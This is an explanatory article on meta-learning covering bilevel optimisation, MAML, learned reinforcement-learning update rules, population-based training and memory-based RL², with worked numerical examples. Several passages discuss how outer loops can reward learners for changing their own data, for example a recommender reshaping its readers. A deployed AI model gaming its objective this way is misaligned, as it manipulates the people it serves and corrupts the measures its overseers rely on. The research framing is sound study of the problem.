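# Meta-learning: how learning systems adapt across tasks, and when training rewards them for changing their own data

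## Tasks, inner loop and outer loop

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses its results on earlier learning problems to improve how it learns. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer picks a training procedure, which fits a model to one problem. In meta-learning, a second learning process makes part of that choice. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes ordinary learning as improving predictions over many data points, and meta-learning as improving a learning algorithm over many episodes of learning.

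Meta-learning uses two nested loops. The inner loop learns a task, and the outer loop uses the inner loop's results as data to change how the inner loop learns. Most of the theory assumes that the tasks don't change during this process, but sometimes they do. A news recommender can score better by predicting its readers' clicks more accurately, or by changing who its readers are so that their clicks become easy to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that adding an outer loop can make a learner start changing its own data.

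### Basic terms

A model is a function that contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures the model's error on a set of data, and training searches for parameters with a low loss. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step the program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

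$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the slope of the loss, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A very small $\alpha$ makes training slow, and a very large one makes it overshoot or diverge. Large neural networks use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples and therefore takes noisy steps. Settings such as $\alpha$, which ordinary training leaves alone, go by the name of hyperparameters.

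Most of this rests on the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same probability distribution and no example affects the chance of seeing any other. A shuffled pile of photographs fits this description well enough. The assumption lets an engineer set some examples aside, test the model on them and treat the result as an estimate of future performance. It also implies that the model's predictions today don't affect the examples that arrive tomorrow, which is false for the news recommender.

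In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It acts in an environment, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy determines where the agent goes and therefore what data it sees, so the i.i.d. assumption fails from the start.

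The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates this with a racing game that gives a reward of 1 at the finish line and nothing before it. With $\gamma = 1$, a slow lap is worth as much as a fast one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and after 200 about 0.13, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the present step counts, and the agent is myopic, meaning that its own training signal gives it no incentive to act for the sake of later rewards.

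### Tasks and where they come from

Hospedales and colleagues loosely define a task as a dataset together with a loss function. In reinforcement learning, a task is an environment with its own rules and rewards. Training tasks come from the task distribution, which is a collection of tasks with their probabilities.

Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs, which can't meaningfully be tested on horses. Suppose we have photographs of many animals but only ten of each, with eight for training, one for validation and one for testing. That is too little to train an ordinary classifier. But telling cats from dogs and telling cats from horses are small tasks with a common structure, because each depends on finding the animal in the picture and attending to its outline, nose and ears. A meta-learner can learn this common structure from many such pairs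 and then learn a new pair from very few pictures.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates meta-learning for reinforcement learning with a robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout, and the pots may be out of sight in a cupboard. Training from scratch in each home would be slow and possibly dangerous. Engineers could train the robot in one kitchen and adjust it afterwards, but the original training would not prepare it for that adjustment. Meta-learning trains it across many kitchens and scores how well it copes after a short time in each. This takes far more data up front than ordinary training, and the resulting procedure may do badly in a kitchen unlike those used in training.

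Testing such a system requires both held-out data and held-out tasks. Within each task, engineers keep some data away from the inner loop and use them to score what it learned. They also keep whole tasks away from the outer loop for the final test. Without these held-out tasks, the test would not reveal what Hospedales and colleagues call meta-overfitting, where the outer loop settles on a way of learning that suits the training tasks but works poorly on other tasks. They find it relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks.

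Meta-learning applies the i.i.d. assumption to tasks as well as to data points. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that training tasks are drawn independently from one environment, and analyses the error that arises when test tasks come from a different one. Letting the environments differ is a weaker assumption than most of the field makes, but the analysis leaves out the case where the learner itself causes the difference.

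### The two-level problem

Apart from small differences in notation, Hospedales and colleagues and Hoppmann and Scholz write the problem the same way:

$$\omega^{*} = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\, L_{\mathcal{T}}\big(\theta_{\mathcal{T}}(\omega),\, D_{\mathcal{T}}^{\text{held-out}}\big)\Big], \qquad \theta_{\mathcal{T}}(\omega) = \text{InnerLoop}\big(\omega,\, D_{\mathcal{T}}^{\text{train}}\big)$$

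Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a task and $p(\mathcal{T})$ is the task distribution. The meta-parameters $\omega$ are whatever the outer loop changes, such as a learning rate, the starting values of a network's parameters, or the loss function that the inner loop minimises. The inner loop takes $\omega$ and the task's training data and produces a learner with parameters $\theta_{\mathcal{T}}(\omega)$. $L_{\mathcal{T}}$ is this learner's loss on the task's held-out data, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over tasks, weighted by their probabilities. The best meta-parameters, $\omega^{*}$, minimise this average. In practice a program averages over a sample of training tasks, because it can't run the inner loop on every possible task. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the discounted reward.

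The outer loop sets $\omega$, and the inner loop must use it. Hospedales and colleagues compare the outer loop to a leader and the inner loop to a follower.

The held-out data in the formula matter because the outer loop can choose $\omega$ badly if it uses only the training loss. Suppose $\omega$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, a common guard against memorising the training examples. A penalty can never improve the fit to the training data, so an outer loop that minimised only the training loss would set the penalty to zero. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly classifies hyperparameter tuning as a problem with training in the inner loop and validation in the outer loop.

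Inner loops run for a limited number of steps and usually stop short of the true minimum. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, proved that the solutions of the problem with a shortened inner loop approach those of the exact problem as the number of steps grows. The proof assumes fairly mild smoothness and boundedness conditions, and a single best answer to the inner problem for each $\omega$. The guarantee no longer holds when several answers fit the training data equally well, and neural networks generally have many such answers, because gradient descent may arrive at one that does worse on the held-out data.

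### One outer step, with numbers

A simple example is a model whose single parameter $\theta$ is its prediction for every input. The training examples average 4 and the held-out examples average 3. Up to a constant, the loss on each set is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and that set's average. The inner loop starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes two gradient steps. The only meta-parameter is the learning rate $\alpha$, which starts at 0.1.

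1. The inner loop runs. The first step moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way from 0 to 4, which is 0.4. The next covers a tenth of the remaining distance and ends at 0.76.
2. The outer loop scores the result on the held-out data. The loss is $\tfrac12(0.76-3)^2$, about 2.51.
3. It then computes how this score depends on $\alpha$. After two steps $\theta = 4\,(1-(1-\alpha)^2)$, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the parameter grows by 7.2 per unit of $\alpha$, and the held-out loss changes by $(0.76-3)\times 7.2$, about −16.1 per unit.
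4. The outer loop takes its own gradient step, with its own step size of 0.01, and $\alpha$ rises from 0.10 to about 0.26.

If the inner loop now starts again from zero, it ends near 1.82 and the held-out loss falls to about 0.70. Repeated outer steps bring $\alpha$ to 0.5, where two inner steps end at exactly 3. If the outer loop were scored on the training data instead, it would bring $\alpha$ to 1 and the inner loop would end at 4.

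With more than one task, the only change is that the outer step uses the mean of the tasks' slopes. Suppose a second task's training examples and held-out examples both average −2. Its slope at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about −5.8, so the mean over both tasks is about −11.0, and the outer step moves $\alpha$ to 0.21 instead.

Step 3 is demanding for real networks because the program has to trace the effect of $\alpha$ back through every inner step, and storing all those steps can exhaust the memory. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) avoids storing them all by running the training exactly backwards to recover the earlier steps. An outer loop can also work without slopes, by trying several settings and keeping whichever scores best. Population-based training (PBT) does something similar with many learners in parallel.

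Krueger and colleagues call the number of inner steps per outer step the interval, which is two in the example. Its length affects what the outer loop favours. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows this for learning rates, using a loss shaped like a valley, steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noise in the slopes. The noise makes the parameters jitter across the steep directions. Cutting the learning rate reduces the jitter and lowers the loss at once, but it also stalls progress along the shallow directions, where much of the long-run gain lies. An outer loop with a short horizon, meaning that its score covers few inner steps, measures the immediate gain but not the lost progress. On standard neural-network benchmarks, outer loops with a horizon of 100 steps minimised their score successfully, but because the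 score covered too few steps, the learning rates they chose were too small by several orders of magnitude.

### Many tasks or one

Multi-task meta-learning trains on many tasks and aims to do well on new ones from the same distribution. The animal classifier and the robot cook are both examples. Single-task meta-learning uses the outer loop to improve learning on one task, and *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as using the same task for meta-training and meta-testing. The formula covers both kinds, since a distribution may contain a single task. Hospedales and colleagues note that, with a single task, an engineer can split the training set in different ways to get several learning episodes.

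Multi-task work and hyperparameter tuning differ in what the engineer keeps at the end. Franceschi and colleagues observe that the goal in multi-task work is a good $\omega$, and the individual learners are only a means of finding it. Hyperparameter tuning uses $\omega$ to get one good learner. *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) is a clear single-task example. It adjusts the learning rate by gradient descent during the training run, which brings the results from a badly chosen initial rate closer to those from a well-tuned one.

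The timing also differs, and this introduces data shift. Beck and colleagues point out that when there is only one task, the outer loop has to make its changes during training, because no learning would remain afterwards to benefit from the improved $\omega$. The learner's parameters usually carry over without a reset, and in reinforcement learning the data keep changing as the policy changes. Beck and colleagues add that researchers often count the ability to react to these changes as an advantage of meta-learning.

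In a typical multi-task set-up, each task begins with a fresh learner in a fresh environment, so a learner's effects on its surroundings tend to disappear when the task ends. In a single continuing run, those effects can last, and a later outer step may score the learner on data that its earlier behaviour shaped. Krueger and colleagues studied only the single-task case, which they chose for simplicity, so their results do not automatically apply to systems that meet a new task each time.

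Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as meta-learning. Hospedales and colleagues exclude random search over hyperparameters and similar methods, Krueger and colleagues count adaptive hyperparameter tuning as single-task meta-learning, and Beck and colleagues see no clear boundary. The label hardly matters for questions about data shift, because any outer process that repeatedly selects or adjusts learners by their results raises the same issue.

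### Early history and the revival

The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987). Schmidhuber argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses for solving. He proposed applying the strategies to themselves under a kind of evolutionary pressure, but conceded that the computers of the day were nowhere near powerful enough. Proposals to train such systems by gradient descent followed in 1991, and a version for reinforcement learning in 1995. *Learning to Learn* (1998), edited by Thrun and Pratt, brought together work from across the field and compared it with human learning. People often generalise correctly from a single example because they have learned how to generalise. Under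 Thrun's working definition, a learner learns to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen. Hospedales and colleagues consider this too broad for present use because it includes methods with no explicit outer objective.

Meta-learning revived with deep learning, as much larger datasets and more computing power became available. In 2016 Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a neural network to do the work of a hand-written optimiser. Two other methods appeared within about a year: model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which learns starting parameters that adapt quickly, and RL², which adapts through a network's memory. Beck and colleagues found that most of the literature on meta-reinforcement learning dates from after 2016.

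Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to language models. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) applies it to an AI agent's harness, the code that writes a model's prompts and runs its tools. The inner loop improves the harness for one task over a fixed number of rounds. The outer loop revises the instructions for making these improvements, with separate tasks held out for testing. The stated aim is faster adaptation, but the outer loop's score counts only the best final result on each task, not progress along the way.

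*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reverses the two terms, describing a trained language model as the inner loop and associating the examples in a user's prompt with the outer loop. Beck and colleagues follow the older convention, in which adaptation to the examples at hand is the inner loop and the training that made it possible is the outer loop. The older convention is easier to reason with because it uses "outer" only for the process that changes how the learning happens.

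## Adapting by changing weights

A neural network's parameters are mostly weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. In the most familiar kind of meta-learning, the inner loop adapts by changing these weights, as ordinary training does. The outer loop may choose the starting weights, replace the rule that updates them, or run many learners in parallel and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones. These designs differ in what the outer loop can change and in how long a period of learning its score covers. Both differences matter once a learner can affect its own data.

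### Learned starting weights

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) kept gradient descent as the inner loop and used the outer loop to learn the initial weights. The method, MAML, works with any model that gradient descent can train.

1. The program draws a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task $i$, it copies the shared starting weights $\theta$ and takes a gradient step on a handful of that task's examples: $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$.
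3. It measures the loss of the adapted weights $\theta'_i$ on fresh examples from the same task.
4. It moves the starting weights in the direction that lowers the sum of these losses: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$.
5. It discards the adapted weights and begins again from the new $\theta$.

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes of the inner and outer loops. The inner loop may take several steps instead of one.

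Step 4 needs some care. The program measures the loss at the adapted weights, but it has to know how that loss depends on the starting weights, so it must trace the dependence back through the inner step. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta'_i) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta'_i).$$

The last factor is the slope of the loss at the adapted weights. The factor in brackets measures how much of a small shift in the starting weights remains after the inner step. It contains $\nabla^2 L_i$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Where the curvature is high and the step doesn't overshoot, the inner step cancels most of the shift, so the starting point hardly matters for that task.

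Computing second derivatives takes an extra pass through the network. The first-order shortcut drops the bracketed factor and moves the starting weights along the slope at the adapted weights. Finn and colleagues tested the shortcut on MiniImagenet, a standard set of small photographs, by having the model sort pictures into five classes it had not seen before. With one example picture per class, full MAML got 48.7% right and the shortcut 48.1%, a gap well inside the margin of error. With five examples per class, both got about 63%. The shortcut made the computation about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that it works because their networks are nearly linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero.

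For comparison, guessing would get 20% right, and a network pretrained in the ordinary way got 29% after fine-tuning on one example per class.

A simpler experiment with sine waves shows the difference from ordinary pretraining more clearly. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to fit the wave from a few points. Joint training on all the waves worked badly because the same input has a different right answer on each wave, and the resulting network couldn't adapt to five points without overfitting. A network that started from MAML's weights could adapt with five points. It could fit both halves of the range even when all the points lay in one half, so the starting weights evidently contained something about the general shape of sine waves. Finn and colleagues had trained those weights to do well after a single inner step, but further steps kept improving the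 fit.

In reinforcement learning, the program has to collect new experience with the adapted policy before it can score that policy. Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated robots that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. The robots performed well after two or three gradient steps from MAML's initial weights. Adapting from ordinary pretrained weights was much slower, and in some cases worse than starting from random weights.

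### Two tasks, worked through

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and there are two equally likely tasks, each with loss $\tfrac12 a(w-c)^2$, where $c$ is the best weight for the task and $a$ is the curvature. The slow task has $a=1$ and $c=0$, and the fast task has $a=4$ and $c=10$. The inner loop takes one step of size 0.2.

Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses as they stand. The fast task has four times the curvature, so it pulls four times as hard, and the minimum is at

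$$w = \frac{1\times 0 + 4 \times 10}{1+4} = 8.$$

With MAML, the program first works out where one inner step leads. The slope of the loss is $a(w-c)$, so the step multiplies the distance to $c$ by $1-0.2a$. On the slow task this factor is 0.8, and a fifth of the error disappears. On the fast task it is 0.2, and four fifths disappear. The loss after the step is therefore

$$\tfrac12\, a(1-0.2a)^2 (w-c)^2,$$

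which gives the slow task a weight of $1\times 0.8^2 = 0.64$ in the outer objective and the fast task $4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. The minimum moves to

$$w = \frac{0.64 \times 0 + 0.16\times 10}{0.64+0.16} = 2.$$

The MAML start is close to the slow task's solution because one step brings the model most of the way to the other task's solution. The first-order shortcut leaves out one of the two factors of $1-0.2a$, so the tasks get equal weights of 0.8 and the start settles at 5. The shortcut did no harm on MiniImagenet, but it does harm in this example, where the curvature is large and differs between the tasks.

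| Start | Mean loss before adapting | Slow task after one step | Fast task after one step | Mean loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, $w=8$ | 20 | 20.48 | 0.32 | 10.4 |
| First-order MAML, $w=5$ | 31.25 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Full MAML, $w=2$ | 65 | 1.28 | 5.12 | 3.2 |

Before any adaptation, the MAML start has by far the highest loss of the three. The outer objective counts only the loss after the inner loop has run, so the best start also depends on how many steps the inner loop takes. With two inner steps instead of one, the weights become about 0.41 and 0.006, and the best start drops to about 0.15.

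Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derived this weighting for linear regression, with an extra term for the noise in slopes that come from few examples. They call a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it. MAML improves a lot on joint training only if some tasks are much harder than others, though not so hard that one step achieves nothing. The solutions of the hard tasks must also lie close together and far from those of the easy tasks. If there are enough examples to adapt on, joint training's excess loss after adaptation is roughly

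$$1 + \frac{R^2}{r}$$

times MAML's, where $R$ is the distance between the centres of the two groups of solutions and $r$ measures how widely the hard tasks' solutions scatter. The excess loss is whatever remains above the best possible on each task. If the hard tasks' solutions are scattered widely, no single start is near them all and the advantage mostly disappears.

Collins and colleagues found similar patterns in small neural networks and in image classification. They also cite several image classification studies in which training without an inner loop did about as well as MAML. These studies are consistent with their result, since MAML's advantage depends on the mix of tasks, but they mean that MAML's extra computation isn't always worthwhile.

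### Learned update rules

MAML learns where gradient descent starts, but an engineer still chooses everything else, including the loss that the inner loop minimises. In reinforcement learning, that leaves a lot to design by hand. Most algorithms train the agent to predict how much reward it can expect from each situation (its value function), then use the predictions to decide which actions to make more likely. Researchers developed these rules over decades. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to learn the whole rule, including what the agent should predict.

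With their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent produces two outputs in every situation, the usual action probabilities and a vector of 30 numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. After every 20 time steps, a recurrent neural network processes those steps in reverse order. Its inputs are the rewards, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's vectors for the current and next situations. For each step, it outputs how far to raise or lower the probability of that action and what the vector should have been. Gradient steps then adjust the agent accordingly. Because the network's inputs don't include the agent's observations or which action it chose, the same rule can train agents in very different games.

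The outer loop trains this network with meta-gradients. Many agents, each with fresh random weights, share one update rule and go through separate lifetimes in different environments. The program calculates how a small change in the rule would affect the updated agents' reward, tracing the effect back through the agents' updates as MAML does through its inner step. Ideally it would trace the effect through a whole lifetime and maximise the reward the agent earns at the end. That takes too much memory, so Oh and colleagues traced it through only a limited number of updates at a time, using a sliding window.

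The training environments were simple toys, mostly small grids with objects to collect. By the end, the agents' vectors encoded something like a value function for several discount factors at once, although nothing in the set-up required this. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, on most of these environments. On Atari video games, which were not among the training environments, LPG trained agents that surpassed human scores in 14 games, though it was behind A2C overall. Adding more kinds of toy environment improved the Atari results, which suggested that a richer training set might improve the method further.

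### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DeepMind's DiscoRL, which again learns the update rule from the experience of many agents, but in complex games instead of toy environments. As before, the agents make extra predictions, and the outer loop determines what those predictions mean.

The rule is a neural network called the meta-network. It takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. The agent's loss measures how far its outputs were from these targets, and gradient descent reduces this loss. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents train towards meaningless targets and learn nothing useful.

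To improve the rule, DeepMind ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. After the agents had made some updates, the program estimated how well they performed and differentiated through the updates to find which direction of change in the meta-network would have made them perform better. It then adjusted the meta-network in that direction. Gaspard (2026), who reran the procedure on a small scale, reports in *GREMLIN* that DiscoRL's agents had lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps, after which new agents replaced them. The rule therefore had to work for both beginners and experienced agents. After discovery, the team froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch.

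The first version, Disco57, learned from the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules had achieved. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games can't dominate it. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player's score is 1.

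This test used new agents, but on the same games on which the rule was discovered. Transfer to other games is stronger evidence of a general algorithm. Disco57 performed well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on Crafter and NetHack, without further changes to the rule. The observations and actions in these games are very different from those in Atari. The rule also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used to discover it.

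For the second version, Disco103, DeepMind added ProcGen and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to the training set, making 103 environments in all. These additions could no longer serve as tests of transfer, so the team compared both versions on Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban, where Disco103 performed better. The rule improved when the training environments were more numerous, varied and difficult, and when the agents collected more experience in them.

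Discovery took a lot of compute. According to Gaspard, Disco103 required 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU v3 cores. Discovery also took an amount of experience that few other groups could match. Disco57 needed about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total, to reach its best rule.

Gaspard's tests suggest some limits. With compact agents and 4 million steps of training, Disco103 beat DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on two of six small control and Atari tasks and lost on the other four. These agents had much less training than DiscoRL's usual 200 million Atari frames, and they read the games' memory instead of the screen. The comparison therefore doesn't overturn the published results, but it shows that a rule can be excellent for large agents with long training and fairly ordinary elsewhere. Gaspard also discovered a new rule on sixteen artificial games whose dynamics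 and rewards came from random neural networks. Agents using this rule outscored agents using the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, but fell short of DQN on most.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in a setting that its discovery had not covered. The agent's partner was also learning, so each one's updates changed the other's data. The results were mixed. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did slightly worse than before when paired with the untrained version of its partner. With eight times as much training, teams using Disco103 overtook those using a standard hand-designed method. In a cooperative cooking game, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with the hand-designed method, which had learned habits that worked only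 with each other.

### Other ways to find a rule

Update rules can also be learned without a meta-gradient. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the same components of reinforcement learning. One is evolution, which tries many random variations of a neural-network rule, trains an agent with each, and moves the rule towards the variations that gave the best final reward. A second method trains another neural network to imitate a rule that an outer loop has already found, and a third searches for a short formula that does the same. A fourth asks a language model to write new rules as code, showing it how its earlier attempts scored.

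No method did best in every case, and the number of inputs to the rule made the most difference. For a component that limits how far each update may change the policy, the language model's rules did worst in the environments used for the search and best in new ones. The search had started from PPO, a widely used hand-written algorithm, and the proposals never moved far from it, which helps explain this. The language model also did best by a wide margin on a simple optimiser that uses only the parameter, its gradient and its recent gradients. On an optimiser with many more inputs, such as how long training has gone on and which units have become inactive, both the language model and the search for formulas failed badly, and only neural rules could use all the inputs.

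Goldie and colleagues conclude that a language model is a good choice for finding a rule when the inputs are few and easy to understand and a decent rule already exists to start from. It needs to test only tens of candidates, and people can read the result. Evolution and meta-gradients need far more experience and produce rules that are nearly impossible to interpret, but they handle complicated inputs better. Copying a learned rule into a fresh network of the same size takes no new experience and sometimes improves its performance in new environments, perhaps because the copy leaves out some quirks of the original.

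I would not lean on the exact ranking.

Each method had only one meta-training run per component, and the language model's rules had an advantage because their learning rates were tuned separately for each test environment. The language model was o3-mini, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so its trouble with many inputs is weak evidence about how a current model would perform.

The two methods were also trained over very different horizons. LPG's meta-gradient covers only a limited window of the agent's updates. The optimiser with many inputs, which was trained by evolution, runs through an agent's entire training, potentially tens of thousands of steps, before it gets a score. A short horizon keeps meta-gradients from exploding or vanishing, but it biases them, for the same reason that short horizons led to far too small learning rates in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Evolution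 avoids this bias because it uses only the final score, but it requires a great many complete training runs.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, wanted to tune settings such as the learning rate without paying for a long series of training runs. Population-based training (PBT) does it within one run, using a population of learners that train in parallel. Their experiments used between 10 and 80. The learners start with different random weights and different settings, and then repeat this cycle:

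1. Each learner trains by gradient descent, with its own settings, for a given number of steps.
2. The program evaluates each learner on the measure that the engineers care about, such as its reward in recent episodes.
3. Each learner in the bottom 20% picks a learner at random from the top 20% and copies both its weights and its settings, losing its own.
4. The program perturbs each copied setting, multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.
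5. All the learners carry on training from the weights they now have.

The learners needn't reach step 2 at the same time. Each compares its score with the others' latest scores whenever it has trained for long enough. In reinforcement learning, learners did this every 1 to 10 million steps of experience, and in machine translation, every 2,000 training steps. A translation run lasted 400,000 steps, so each learner went through about 200 rounds of possible replacement.

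The measure in step 2 can differ from the loss in step 1, and the program doesn't need the measure's slope. For translation, the inner loop minimised an ordinary training loss while the outer loop selected for BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches human ones. Gradient descent usually can't optimise BLEU directly. PBT scored 22.65 on the test set, compared with 22.30 for a baseline that engineers had tuned heavily by hand. On a set of 3D maze and navigation tasks, it averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search that used the same number of learners.

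Ordinary hyperparameter tuning keeps the best settings and trains again from scratch. PBT also keeps the weights, so a learner's copies inherit what it has learned. Jaderberg and colleagues note that this helps in reinforcement learning because if one agent happens to explore well and finds a good strategy, the strategy soon spreads to the others. They also tested copying weights and settings separately. Copying only weights helped somewhat, but copying both gave the best results. Using PBT's final settings throughout a new run didn't give the full benefit, because the best settings changed during training.

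A toy problem in the same paper shows what copying weights can do. The true score depends on two numbers and peaks at 1.2 when both are 0. Two learners start with both numbers at 0.9. One learner's training signal covers only the first number, and the other's covers only the second. If they train separately, each learner corrects its own number, leaves the other at 0.9, and ends with a score of about 0.4. If the learner with the lower true score copies the other's numbers every four steps and slightly perturbs its own training signal, the pair reaches the optimum. Most of the gain comes from the copying.

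Copying can spread a habit through a population quickly. Suppose that in a population of 40, the bottom eight learners copy from the top eight in every round, and one learner's weights contain a habit that reliably puts it in the top eight. Suppose also that gradient descent neither strengthens nor removes the habit. Eight learners copy from eight, so each top learner is copied once per round on average. The habit spreads from one learner to two, four and then eight. After that, all of the top eight have it, so it gains eight learners a round until it reaches all 40, about seven rounds after it began. A translation run had time for nearly thirty times as many rounds.

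This makes PBT a stronger outer loop than its usual description as a tuning method suggests, and it is why Krueger and colleagues could use PBT to test whether an outer loop changes the behaviour of short-sighted learners. But PBT selects greedily, so a learner that is behind when compared may have its weights replaced even if it would have come out ahead later. Populations of ten or fewer tended to give poorer and less consistent results, while 20 to 40 learners were enough for steady improvement.

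*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) models PBT mathematically as fast learning of weights combined with slow selection and mutation of settings. If the population is very large and learning is much faster than selection, each learner's weights settle into a probability distribution that depends only on its settings. Selection then acts on the average score that each choice of settings produces, and PBT approximately solves the two-level problem. In this limit, it makes no difference which weights a learner copied, because further training soon erases the effect. Large networks in a real run don't settle between rounds, so the copied weights still matter.

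### What each outer loop can change, and how far ahead

| Design | What the outer loop changes | What its score covers | What carries over to the next outer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Starting weights | Loss after one or a few inner steps | The starting weights; adapted learners disappear |
| Update rule trained by meta-gradients | The rule | Reward after a limited run of updates | The rule, and each agent until its lifetime ends |
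| Update rule trained by evolution | The rule | Final reward after a whole training run | The rule |
| PBT | Weights and settings | Recent performance at each comparison | Every surviving learner and its copies |

Selection can build up over a longer time than the score's horizon. MAML has a short horizon and, as in most multi-task set-ups, an adapted learner has no later step in which to benefit from anything it did. PBT may also compare learners on a short stretch of recent performance, but the winners continue from where they were, so a change that a learner made 50,000 steps ago still affects selection if it affects the learner's score today.

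The methods also assign credit differently. A meta-gradient estimates how the score would change if the rule had been slightly different during the updates in its window, treating everything before the window as part of the starting conditions. PBT makes no such estimate and copies the whole learner, whether its high score came from better settings, useful knowledge in the weights, luck, or data that happened to be easier to predict.

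## Adapting through memory

The inner loop in the designs above learns by changing weights, but a network with a memory can learn a new task while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The weights determine how each input changes the hidden state, so the state depends on all the inputs so far. With suitable weights, these changes can work as a learning algorithm. In memory-based meta-learning, the outer loop searches for such weights across many tasks, and the inner loop is the network running on a single task.

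### Reinforcement learning inside a recurrent network

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Agents of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game, while the human player they were compared with had practised for two hours. Duan and colleagues put the difference down to prior knowledge, which the agents lacked. Instead of designing a faster algorithm by hand, they used a slow, standard one to train a recurrent network that learns quickly:

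1. The program draws a task from the task distribution, such as a maze with its own layout, and clears the network's hidden state.
2. The network plays several episodes of that task. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next. The weights don't change.
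4. When the series of episodes ends, the program clears the hidden state and draws another task. After a batch of such series, the slow algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a whole series.

The set-up has no separate reward for exploring. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that the agent needs to explore because several episodes are scored together. For example, suppose a slot machine has two levers. The first always pays 0.6. The second pays either 1 on every pull or nothing on every pull, with equal chance. An agent scored on a single pull should take the first lever, because the second is worth only 0.5 on average. Over ten pulls, the first lever pays a total of 6. An agent that tries the second lever once and remembers the result can get 10 half the time and 5.4 the other half, an average of 7.7.

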